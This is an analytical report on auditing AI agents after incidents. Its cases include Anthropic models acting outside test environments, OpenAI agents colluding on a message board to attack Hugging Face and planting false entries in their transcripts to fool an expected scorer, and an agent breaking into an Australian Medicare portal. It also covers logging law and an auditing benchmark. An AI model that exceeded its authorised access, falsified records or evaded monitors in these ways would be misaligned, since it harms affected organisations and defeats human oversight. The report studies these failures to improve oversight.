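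The search found the Mythos 5 incident again, so the second-stage reviewer did better on it than the Opus 4.8 monitor. Anthropic does not specify which Claude model it used or whether that model saw the reasoning. Anthropic also already knew about this incident, so the result doesn't show whether the reviewer would recognise an unknown case in which the agent argued just as persuasively.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

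In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (training models to behave as intended). A misunderstanding with Irregular had left internet access open, while the prompts told the models that they had none. Anthropic said the models had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise.

In September, Anthropic withdrew its claim about what the models had believed, because the claim was based only on what they had written. It now attributes the incidents to both the misconfiguration and two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

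The change came from replaying parts of the transcripts: researchers returned the model to a chosen point, altered the evidence and observed what it did next. At one point in the Mythos 5 run, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. Yet it still acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of replays, the same as before. It abandoned its original plan in every replay only when researchers added an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet.

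Replaying also weakened a July finding that Anthropic had presented as a hopeful sign. The internal research model had stopped by itself after recognising a real company, but when researchers restarted the run at that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. The original transcript was accurate, but the outcome it recorded was unusual. An auditor with only the transcript could not have discovered this, because replaying requires access to the model.

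Anthropic found no single cause in its training. It thinks that removing some exercises designed to teach models to respect boundaries probably made Mythos 5 worse, and it now calls removing them a mistake.

Anthropic's practical changes, most of which appear in its August post, are mainly preventive. A new classifier looks for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Suppliers that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards must now verify before each evaluation that the environment is closed, state which systems are in scope, and monitor runs continuously. Anthropic has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents and says it will make those monitors harder to mislead.

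### How independent the outside review is

If a different reviewer replaced Claude, Anthropic would still control the records, the search and the publication of the results. Bringing in METR addresses part of this problem. It helped even before METR began its investigation, because assembling the transcripts for outsiders led Anthropic to the January run. The initial eight-week agreement gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information.

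Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to employees'. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly. The team still cannot access customer data or the design of the models. Reuters also reports experts' concern that AI companies choose their own evaluators. METR accepts no payment for its work, but companies give it free access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

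Two METR publications on other subjects show how much the terms of a review can matter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of a risk report using only Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers could not compare the report with the underlying records. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had extensive access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected the supporting evidence, but readers could not check that evidence.

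The public can examine at least one primary record of the incidents, the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, which Anthropic has released. Anthropic said in July that it was withholding other transcripts to protect the affected organisations. Even with full access to those transcripts, an outsider could not tell whether the search had missed an eighth run. To check that, METR would need to examine how Anthropic assembled the 481 million transcripts and compare them with records kept elsewhere, such as Irregular's network logs.

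## The Hugging Face investigation: when the records themselves are false

Anthropic's July review missed a run because its transcript was not in the pool. The OpenAI incident that prompted that review was harder to audit because some agents had learned to put false entries in their own transcripts.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test that requires each agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Most of them had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face and gained access to private data before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

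OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The agents had almost certainly broken a rule, because their instructions told them to use only the specified weakness. The prompts in Anthropic's tests had not limited where the models could look. The investigators had to answer seven questions, including which models took part, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The two main records were a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

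### Were the transcripts complete?

During the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. The investigators could not tell how much of the agents' activity the transcripts covered.

On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, they used the message board to check how complete the transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and they could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. It estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

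For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI selected 1,196 transcripts with a simple text search for the message board's location. These overlapped with the earlier set, and the two together gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. They could link six more to an agent but not to a recorded action, and they could not trace the remaining one.

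Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured slightly over 90 per cent of it. The first figure is a little generous, because identifying who wrote 99 out of 100 messages is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true share as low as about 95 per cent.

Much of the missing activity disappeared when an agent's working environment reset to an earlier state, which also erased the agent's memory. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from an agent that later found its own messages on the board and did not remember sending them.

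The check sampled only from the main message board, so it missed another board that the agents had started five hours earlier and files they had shared on outside services. Transcript scans suggested that these channels carried a small minority of the communication. The investigators also could not rule out that agents had altered the main board. They found only failed attempts to delete messages, but OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July, after agents had gained administrative control of a system that hosted it.

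### Reading the transcripts with AI

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so three people could not have read them all in six days. The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. In each of twelve sweeps, the model searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to alert a human, and rated the examples it found from 1 to 5. Another agent then read and summarised the highest-rated examples and a random selection of the others.

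These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read many messages and excerpts from transcripts themselves, but they had to accept much of the analysis without checking it. One agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled the change as harmless diagnostics. The first reviewing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

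Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis also created a conflict of interest, since about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were running on the same model. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they say they might have missed it.

The order of events was also partly an estimate, because the transcripts did not record when each action happened. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 tests against known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out. The tests came disproportionately from parts of the transcripts with many known times. The estimates are good enough to show how the attack developed over several days, but not always to show which of two agents acted first.

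The investigators say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can examine by hand. Their confidence also varies from finding to finding.

| Finding | Main evidence | How firmly they hold it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board | The board and the transcripts, with the tracing check | Firmly, as an approximate number |
| About 700 joined the attack | A sweep of all the transcripts | As an approximate number; some may have joined only briefly |
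| At least 96 transcripts contain false entries | A sweep with follow-up analysis | As a minimum |
| The agents mainly wanted to learn how their work would be scored | Classification of 100 agents' reasoning | Tentatively |
| No agent erased earlier transcript entries by 13 July | The sweeps found only failed attempts | They think it likely but cannot rule out a success |

### How the false entries came to light

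The agents tampered with their transcripts because they expected a check. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would examine how they had obtained the hidden data, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Firms in the simulated market changed what they produced when they expected penalties, whereas these agents tried to change the evidence. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in doing so.

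Ninety-six transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, contain at least one false entry, meaning a command that the agent did not run or a result that the command did not produce. The share of all entries that are false is much smaller. All the cases the investigators found were small tests of the technique.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra explains how they recognised these tests. The agents wrote in their reasoning that they were about to falsify an entry. The transcript then showed a result that did not match the command, and the agents wrote that the test had worked. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

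An earlier sweep for deception had missed all of this. The investigators found the false entries on their third visit, while following up on that sweep's results, and then ran a sweep specifically for tampering. The tampering sweep also missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so the true number is probably higher than 96.

The method works best on agents that announce what they are doing. If an agent had falsified an entry without mentioning it and made the result plausible, the transcript might have looked normal. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler cases and found none. They argue that there was a long way to go from these tests to large-scale deception, and that some of the agents' intermediate attempts would probably have been visible. The argument is persuasive for agents that shared their progress on a message board, but less so for an agent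 that worked alone.

As in Dai and colleagues' tests, a hash chain would not have exposed these entries. The agents' reasoning exposed them, and a sweep found no sign that agents had tried to manipulate that reasoning. An auditor can't count on reasoning to reveal false entries in future, since an agent that expected a reviewer to read it might not write its plans down.

### What Hugging Face's logs added

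Hugging Face had its own record of the attack. It reconstructed about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigators used Hugging Face's timeline for some technical details of the attack. The timeline also listed 13 July as the date the company cut off the agents' access, which matched the transcripts.

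Hugging Face's logs could serve as an independent record, because a false entry in a transcript at OpenAI would not have changed them. However, the agents had broken into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, so an auditor would need to establish which logs they could have altered.

Hugging Face also noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, though it did not know whose they were. OpenAI caught the activity on 19 July, eleven days after it began, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026), a podcast summary. OpenAI already had logs of what the agents were doing, so it could have detected the activity sooner with better monitoring. But Hugging Face could not tell from its own logs why the agents had attacked it.

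### What the agents' reasoning shows about motive

Early accounts, including The Decoder's, described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. The investigators reached a different conclusion after GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
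| To find a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or they were dividing it up | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

When assigning one main motive to each agent, the model classified about 60 per cent of agents as trying to understand the scorer and about 30 per cent as looking for solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

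The agents' actions are better evidence. Within hours of starting the message board, and more than a day before the attack, they had found another way to work out the correct answers, so they had little need to steal them. They kept going because they believed a correct answer would fail if the scorer saw how they had obtained it.

The written reasoning is also good evidence that many agents recognised they were exceeding their task. In a check of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often acknowledged this, and the investigators found none that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the test. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one agent decided not to participate. The sweep for attempts to alert humans found three to six agents that considered alerting someone, but none of them did.

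What the agents did *not* write is harder to interpret. The sweeps found plenty of reasoning about getting past automated checks but very little about hiding things from people. The agents may not have been trying to deceive people, or they may have done so without discussing it. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have missed or played down the examples.

The reasoning also may not show what caused an action. Anthropic withdrew a claim about its models' beliefs after replaying parts of their transcripts with altered evidence. The investigators at OpenAI could not run the same kind of test on the unreleased research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

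They also could not determine why the agents were so willing to help one another. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, so they may have treated requests on the message board as instructions. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover this question.

### Who set the terms

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded earlier incidents in training, where agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. It also excluded the following week, when agents gained full administrative control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the cluster breach, which may have been more dangerous than the one at Hugging Face.

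The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned remedies were adequate. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they could not search the company's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They saw no sign that OpenAI had removed anything from the transcripts, but they relied mainly on the company's assurance for this.

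The investigators had the right to publish the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 quoted passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to quote only 30 in the published report, so many of the passages there are paraphrased. The investigators say at the start of the published report that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, but readers cannot check this for themselves.

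Critics think these terms gave OpenAI too much control. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* discusses the investigation under the heading "Scoped to fail" but does not criticize the investigators. Other critics object that a review is not independent if the company being reviewed chooses the questions, can redact the report and decides whether to invite the reviewers back.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and they say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They also credit OpenAI with answering questions openly, sharing over a thousand transcripts and setting an excellent precedent by involving outsiders before its own investigation was finished.

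The history of the visits supports both sides. On 3 August, the investigators proposed a broader set of data, but OpenAI chose to continue with the existing set because assembling the rest would take too long. OpenAI provided much more data after the tracing check showed how little the first set covered. So the investigators got better evidence by measuring what was missing, but only because OpenAI was willing to respond.

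### METR's proposal for finding root causes

METR had published a more ambitious plan before the investigation began. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to systematically record incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions. Independent researchers would lead the investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. METR had already documented 44 incidents at several companies.

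Under the plan, investigators would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, which would include checking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies would address it.

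The investigation at OpenAI covered parts of the first stage but none of the second.

| Access that METR proposes | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with a bit over 90 per cent of activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
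| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | None |

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was one of these narrower investigations. A later team could extend it only if OpenAI preserved the research model, its training data and the original records, and gave outsiders access to them.

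## Public agencies: legal duties to keep records and the power to audit

OpenAI decided which records the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could see. Public agencies have less freedom because the law can require them to keep records and give reasons, and people can challenge their decisions in court. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact, as Caputo reports in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026).

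### Five questions about a benefit refusal

Caputo wants agencies to use AI to replace form letters, which often leave people unable to tell why an agency refused their claim. In his example, an agency sends a claimant a letter explaining that her medical evidence did not show she was unable to do sedentary work, and that an expert found jobs she could still do. The agency also lists the evidence she would need for an appeal.

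A letter this clear could still announce an unlawful decision. Legal systems word the tests differently, but a check of legality generally covers five questions. Suppose one agent extracts the facts from a claimant's documents, a second recommends a decision, and an official signs the refusal. (This agency and its rules are invented.)

| Question | What a record can settle | What needs judgement by a person or court |
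|---|---|---|
| Was the agency competent? | Whether the official who signed held the power to refuse claims that day | Whether a disputed statute gives the agency this power at all |
| Did it follow the procedure? | Whether the claimant got the required 30 days to send evidence | Whether a mistake was serious enough to invalidate the refusal |
| Did it establish the facts? | Whether the medical report is on file and the agent copied it correctly | Whether the evidence shows that she can do sedentary work |
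| Did it give adequate reasons? | Whether the letter addresses each condition for the benefit | Whether the reasons are adequate, and whether they are the real ones |
| Did it use its discretion lawfully? | Whether the file mentions the exception for hardship | Whether anyone properly considered it, and whether refusing it was reasonable |

If the doctor wrote that the claimant could sit for two hours a day and the first agent entered six, an auditor can find the error by comparing the entry with the report, provided the agency kept the report and not just the agent's summary. If two doctors disagree, an auditor cannot tell from a log which of them to believe. US courts often ask only whether an agency's judgement was plausible, as Caputo notes, so a court may uphold a refusal that is wrong.

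Reasons are hard to check because someone can write them after the decision. Caputo warns that an AI-written explanation should give the agency's actual reasons, not a later justification designed to discourage appeals, and he acknowledges that officials' letters have the same problem. An auditor can check the letter against a time-stamped record. If the record shows that the second agent recommended refusal because of a missing form, but the letter cites medical evidence, someone must explain the discrepancy. Even if the two match, the reasons may be incomplete.

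Sometimes the facts are complete and the law is unclear. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, separates such cases from the clear ones. He divides the actions a government could take, $\mathcal{A}$, into the clearly permissible $\mathcal{P}$, the clearly impermissible $\mathcal{I}$ and the contested $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\mathcal{A} = \mathcal{P} \sqcup \mathcal{U} \sqcup \mathcal{I}, \qquad R(a) \in \{\text{Pass}, \text{Flag}\}$$

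Here $R$ is a compliance check on action $a$. A flagged action is delayed, revised or blocked. Peterson describes the result as administrative screening, not a final legal ruling, and warns that later governments could learn how to pass such checks while abusing their power.

An audit report should not count a contested case as "undecidable", because better logging could not resolve a dispute about what the statute means. The auditor should pass that question to a lawyer or a court.

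### A million published decisions from Greece

Greek public bodies must publish their administrative decisions on the Diavgeia platform, which holds more than 71 million of them. In *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight*, Antoniou, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) converted 1,061,438 decisions from 2021 into text that a program can search. These decisions include procurement, budget allocations, hiring approvals and board resolutions.

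Each decision has a unique code, so listing the decisions in scope is easier than it was in the retailer's audit. But the list includes only decisions that public bodies published, without the case files behind them. An auditor could check who signed a contract and which law it cites, but usually not whether the facts in it are true.

The researchers first tested whether language models could separate the standard wording in a decision from its specific content. They took 100 pairs of decisions that people had judged to share a template, and swapped the specific content within each pair. If a model had separated the parts correctly, each decision should have turned into the other. With GPT-5, the results differed from the real decisions in about 1 per cent of the words.

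An auditor could use this method to look for formulaic reasons. If an agency uses the same sentence to reject the hardship exception in 4,000 refusals, it may not have considered anyone's circumstances. But standard wording isn't unlawful in itself, so a person would have to read some of the files.

The researchers also built a system that answers questions about the decisions. It finds up to eight decisions by keyword search and gives them to a language model. Another model wrote 500 test questions with correct answers, and the system got 66.6 per cent of them right. People also checked its answers to 20 questions about five organisations and found 14 right, 3 partly right and 3 wrong. The paper reports this as 85 per cent, but its formula counts a partly correct answer as half, which gives 77.5 per cent. The system always identified the signatories correctly but was weaker at adding up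 amounts of money.

These scores are weak evidence of how well the system would audit large bodies. None of the five organisations had more than six decisions in the test, so the eight search results the system reads could include all of an organisation's decisions. The Aristotle University of Thessaloniki has 24,997 decisions in the dataset. To support a claim about all of them, an auditor would have to apply the check to each one.

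None of the tests measured whether a decision was lawful. Antoniou and colleagues do *propose* a system for reviewing decisions, in which several AI agents with different roles would debate each newly published one:

- A legal coherence agent would compare it with legislation and earlier decisions.
- A budget compliance agent would simulate its effect on public finances.
- A procedural integrity agent would look at deadlines, signatures and the type of decision.
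- A citizen fairness agent would consider how it affects different groups.

The agents would then report where they agreed and disagreed. Nobody has built or tested this system. As described, none of the four agents would check the stated facts against the case file, even though a benefit refusal could rest on a factual error. Agreement among the four would also be weak evidence that a decision was lawful if they all used the same language model.

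### What the EU AI Act requires

The Greek platform contains the finished decisions, but auditing the agents that helped to make a decision also requires their logs. The EU AI Act generally treats a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and it imposes three duties that matter here. The *provider* is the organisation that develops the system, and the *deployer* is the one that uses it, such as a benefits agency.

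| Duty | Who has it | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Provider | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Retention (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | Each must keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise |
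| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Provider and deployer | The design must let people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The deployer must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority |

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, including benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products other EU safety laws cover. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

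Article 12 sets out what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A benefits system's log could therefore be lawful without recording which medical report an agent relied on. As with the firm's email policy, the agency has to work out for itself which records its claims will need.

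The Act also doesn't require a person to approve every refusal. An auditor can count how often officials overrode the agent, but the count doesn't show how carefully they checked its recommendations. If officials accepted all of 10,000 recommendations, the agent may have been very accurate, or the officials may not have checked them. Records of how long officials spent on each file would help an auditor tell which, as would a second review of a sample.

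Six months is a minimum for keeping logs, and it is too short for many audits. Anthropic found one of its incidents about seven months after it happened, so a policy of deleting logs after six months would have destroyed the evidence about a month before the discovery.

The agency can work out a safer period from its audit schedule. If it audits every $T$ months and each audit takes $A$ months, it should keep each log for at least

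$$R \ge T + A.$$

For a yearly audit that takes two months, $R$ is 14 months. If the agency kept its logs for only six months and began auditing last year's refusals in January, the logs from the first half of that year would already be gone. The July and August logs would be deleted during the audit unless someone stopped it. Rules that depend on the missing logs would then be undecidable for more than half of the year.

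Keeping everything for longer increases the privacy risk, because the logs of disability claims contain people's health data. The Act therefore allows data protection law to change the retention period. An agency could keep only the fields that its rules depend on, but preserve the full log of any case under appeal.

### The Medicare portal: 84 days before a warning

Logs are useful only if someone examines them in time. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and read public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament.

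| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gains access to the portal |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the access |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email |
| 15 September | The team confirms that the portal was vulnerable |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
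| 24 September | The government announces it |

The discovery date comes from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, which reports 84 days between the access and the email. The access went undetected for about eight weeks, and OpenAI then took another month to tell the agency. More frequent audits could have shortened only the first delay. The email also went to an address for public tip-offs, where it sat unnoticed for almost 36 hours.

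A six-month retention period would have been long enough here, since OpenAI found the access in August. The discovery was delayed because nobody had looked. Once again, one incident led a company to discover another. OpenAI began its review after the attack on Hugging Face in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The Australian government hadn't noticed the access either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, as Cyprus Mail reports in *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Server logs could help agencies detect such access and check a company's account of it. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. If the portal kept complete logs of its own, investigators could test that statement against a record OpenAI did not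 write.

The public account almost left out the agent's failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare. In September, the deputy prime minister described the agent's contact with three other government websites, including the institute's, as "entirely normal". The later account, based on the tabled documents, included the attempt. An audit that counts only successful intrusions would also have missed it, although it was the first sign that the agent was looking for data it had no permission to see.

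### Audits of the companies that develop AI

OpenAI found the Medicare access by reviewing what its agents had done. An audit of a developer instead checks whether the company follows its safety procedures. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require such audits by independent outsiders when its governor signed SB 315.

The Illinois law applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. From 1 January 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance and assess their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

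According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The audit report must describe any material deviations, the method and any conflicts of interest. The developer has to publish a redacted version within 30 days and keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

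A developer could pass this audit even if one of its agents had broken a rule, because the auditor might confirm that the company has and follows an incident-response procedure without reading the transcript of the Medicare run. A developer whose agents all behaved well could also fail because it never published its framework. An agency that buys a model from an audited developer still doesn't know whether its own AI agents acted lawfully when they refused benefits.

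The Illinois law also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has happened. This requirement would probably not have sped up the warning to Australia. The definition includes catastrophic harm, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk, and nothing published about the Medicare access clearly meets it. Developers also send these reports to authorities in Illinois, not to the organisation whose system an agent entered.

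### Who should audit the agencies

The Illinois law requires an outside auditor for developers, but people disagree about who should check how a public agency uses its agents. One option is to leave it to units inside the agency. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials from six German public bodies. Those bodies had separate units for matters such as data protection and cybersecurity, some of which could veto projects. The units got involved when a project started or changed, but generally did not oversee it after approving it.

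Schmitz and colleagues argue that this arrangement can't keep up with agents, which produce a constant stream of events. They want the departments that use agents to do much of the continuous oversight, alongside central coordination and independent audits. Six people, all from a course that one of the researchers coordinated, are a small basis for a general conclusion, but the argument is plausible. Staff who handle disability claims are likely to notice a strange refusal sooner than a cybersecurity unit. But those staff may have to clear cases quickly and have little reason to look for wrongful refusals, so they shouldn't be the only auditors.

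Inspectors general could provide more independence. In the United States, they audit and investigate an agency from within, but they report to both Congress and the agency's head. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives them access to the agency's records, so they could examine a sample of refusals without permission from the department that runs the agents. They would need staff who understand agent logs. Their independence is also limited, because the president can dismiss the inspectors general of the large departments.

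A central reviewer would need to build that expertise only once and could compare agencies with one another. Caputo suggests a similar but narrower review, in which the White House office that reviews regulations, or an independent body of AI experts, would check samples of the explanations that AI systems give the public about proposed rules. The choice matters because the White House office answers to the same president as most of the agencies it would review.

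Caputo proposes that courts adopt a standard he calls "deference to audit". Judges would check that an agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and would no longer defer to the agency's expertise. The agency would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, versions, tests and monitoring. Some model updates would require a new public procedure because they effectively change the rule the system applies.

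This would let a court rely on one audit for many decisions. It would also give rulings a wider effect, because an order to correct a system changes every later case, whereas overturning one official's decision may not change even that official's next decision. Internal units, inspectors general and a central reviewer could all produce such audits.

The proposal's weakness is that a good system can still make an unlawful decision. If an audit finds that an agent decided 98 per cent of 100,000 claims correctly, about 2,000 people received a wrong decision. A court that deferred to the audit in an individual appeal could overlook the error the claimant was complaining about. The audit is good evidence about the system, but the court still has to answer the five questions in the claimant's case. Courts also see only the cases that people bring, so they can't replace an auditor who samples refusals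 that nobody appealed.

An auditor needs a right to the records. If a supplier runs the agents and controls their logs, the Act's retention duty for deployers does not cover those logs, so the contract has to give the auditor access, as with the bank's outside identity check. Caputo recommends that agencies secure audit rights when they buy AI systems. They should do so before the agents make their first decision, because an auditor cannot check logs that the supplier has already deleted.

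## Checking before, during and after the action

An audit of benefit refusals begins after claimants have received their letters. An organisation can also check an agent before it starts work, by examining its tools and permissions, or check each step while the agent works. The timing of the check affects what evidence is available and what anyone can still do about a problem.

### What evidence exists at each stage

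Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 72 auditing methods, from simple rules to language models, across all three stages in *CatchBench*. Before a run, an auditor has only the agent's configuration (its task and list of capabilities). During the run, the auditor has the trajectory recorded so far, and afterwards the whole trajectory.

An auditor can ask different questions before, during and after the action. For each test, the table includes a trivial baseline, which is the score of a method that does no real auditing.

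| Stage | Question | Data | Measure | Trivial baseline | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Which capabilities does the task not need? | 1,187 configurations | F1 | 0.601 (flag everything) | 0.020–0.695 |
| During | Will this run fail? | 376 coding runs (SWE-Gym) | AUC, average of four points in the run | 0.483 (random) | 0.534–0.818 |
| During | Will this run fail? | 660 customer-service runs (τ-bench) | AUC, average of four points in the run | 0.498 (random) | 0.541–0.645 |
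| After | Did this run fail? | The SWE-Gym runs | AUC | 0.483 (random) | 0.319–0.850 |
| After | Did this run fail? | The τ-bench runs | AUC | 0.498 (random) | 0.490–0.665 |
| After | Which step caused the failure? | 126 failed runs (Who&When) | Share of runs with the right step | 0.119 (random) | 0.048–0.452 |

Three further tests used real runs in which the researchers had planted faults. The researchers don't count these tests as evidence, because neither of their methods for planting faults met their own standards. One method left traces that a simple check could use to find the faults.

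In the test before the run, flagging every capability scores 0.601, because 43 per cent of the capabilities are unnecessary. The best method, a language model, scored 0.695. About 41 per cent of the capabilities it flagged were necessary, and it missed 16 per cent of the unnecessary ones.

Even this modest gain is partly an artefact. In one of the six sources of configurations, the necessary capability always came first in the list. A rule that ignored what the capabilities did and flagged everything after the first item found all 510 unnecessary ones without a mistake. The language model's score of 0.990 on that source is therefore weak evidence of good judgement. Zhao and colleagues regard only two sources as evidence about the methods. The best scores on those two were 0.518 and 0.514, against baselines of 0.388 and 0.154, but language models had supplied the answer key for both.

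In the tests during and after the run, "failure" means that the agent did not complete its task, which happened in about half of the runs. This is different from breaking a rule, because an agent can break a rule to complete a task or fail while following every rule. The results are useful for comparing kinds of evidence, but they don't show how accurately an auditor would find violations.

Seeing the complete trajectory did not guarantee a good verdict. On τ-bench, no method scored above 0.665 after the run had finished. The 0.850 on SWE-Gym came from training one method once. That method averaged 0.774 over twenty random starts, and a more stable method averaged 0.824.

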